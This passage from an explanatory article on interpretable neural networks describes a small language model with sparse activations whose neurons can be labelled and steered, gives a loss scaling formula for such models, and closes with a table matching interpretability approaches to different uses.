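Even without leakage, the readable layer lets the doctor follow only how the scores lead to the diagnosis, not how the network computed the scores from the image.

### Readable neurons without labels chosen in advance

The neurons in the small language model by Korznikov and colleagues are easier to label, but training determines which concepts they represent. Keeping only the eight largest activations in each block forces neurons to specialise. For example, one responds to loud sounds and another to the moral at the end of a story.

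A language model described 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to judge whether each neuron fired in new passages. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Guessing would give 50%. The passages in which a neuron did not fire probably included few near misses, so the 87% may overstate how precise the labels are. A better test changed the activation of a neuron for hunger. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", reversing and strengthening the activation made "eat" much less likely and words such as "spin" more likely.

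The cost was lower than for models with sparse weights. The dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per block, so the readable one needed eight times as many. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and found that

loss ≈ 1.70 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is proportional to the number of neurons in a block and K is the number that stay active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the blocks about 2.3 times wider compensates for that. Whether this holds for larger models is unknown. These had five layers and learned only from short children's stories.

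Like the larger weight-sparse transformers, these models became more readable as they gained neurons. Users can still choose between models in the family, but the readable part can now be in the same model that makes the predictions.

### Which arrangement suits which use

| Use | Arrangement | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting as accurately as possible | The best network from the family, or another kind of model | Error on new cases |
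| Learning about a disease from data | A small network from the family, converted into rules | Its own accuracy, and whether other simple models fit as well |
| Justifying individual decisions | A small network that also makes the predictions, or a concept bottleneck if the small one is too inaccurate | The loss of accuracy, and leakage |
| Letting experts correct intermediate steps | A concept bottleneck | Whether corrections improve the answers |
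| Looking for faults in an existing network | A stand-in | Fidelity on new and unusual cases, and whether it uses the same inputs |
| Studying how language models can perform simple tasks | A family with sparse weights or sparse activations | Whether circuits behave like the full model on new prompts, and whether dense models behave the same way |
| Explaining a particular large language model | Its own neurons, or a sparse model joined to it by bridges | The effects of changes made inside the large model |
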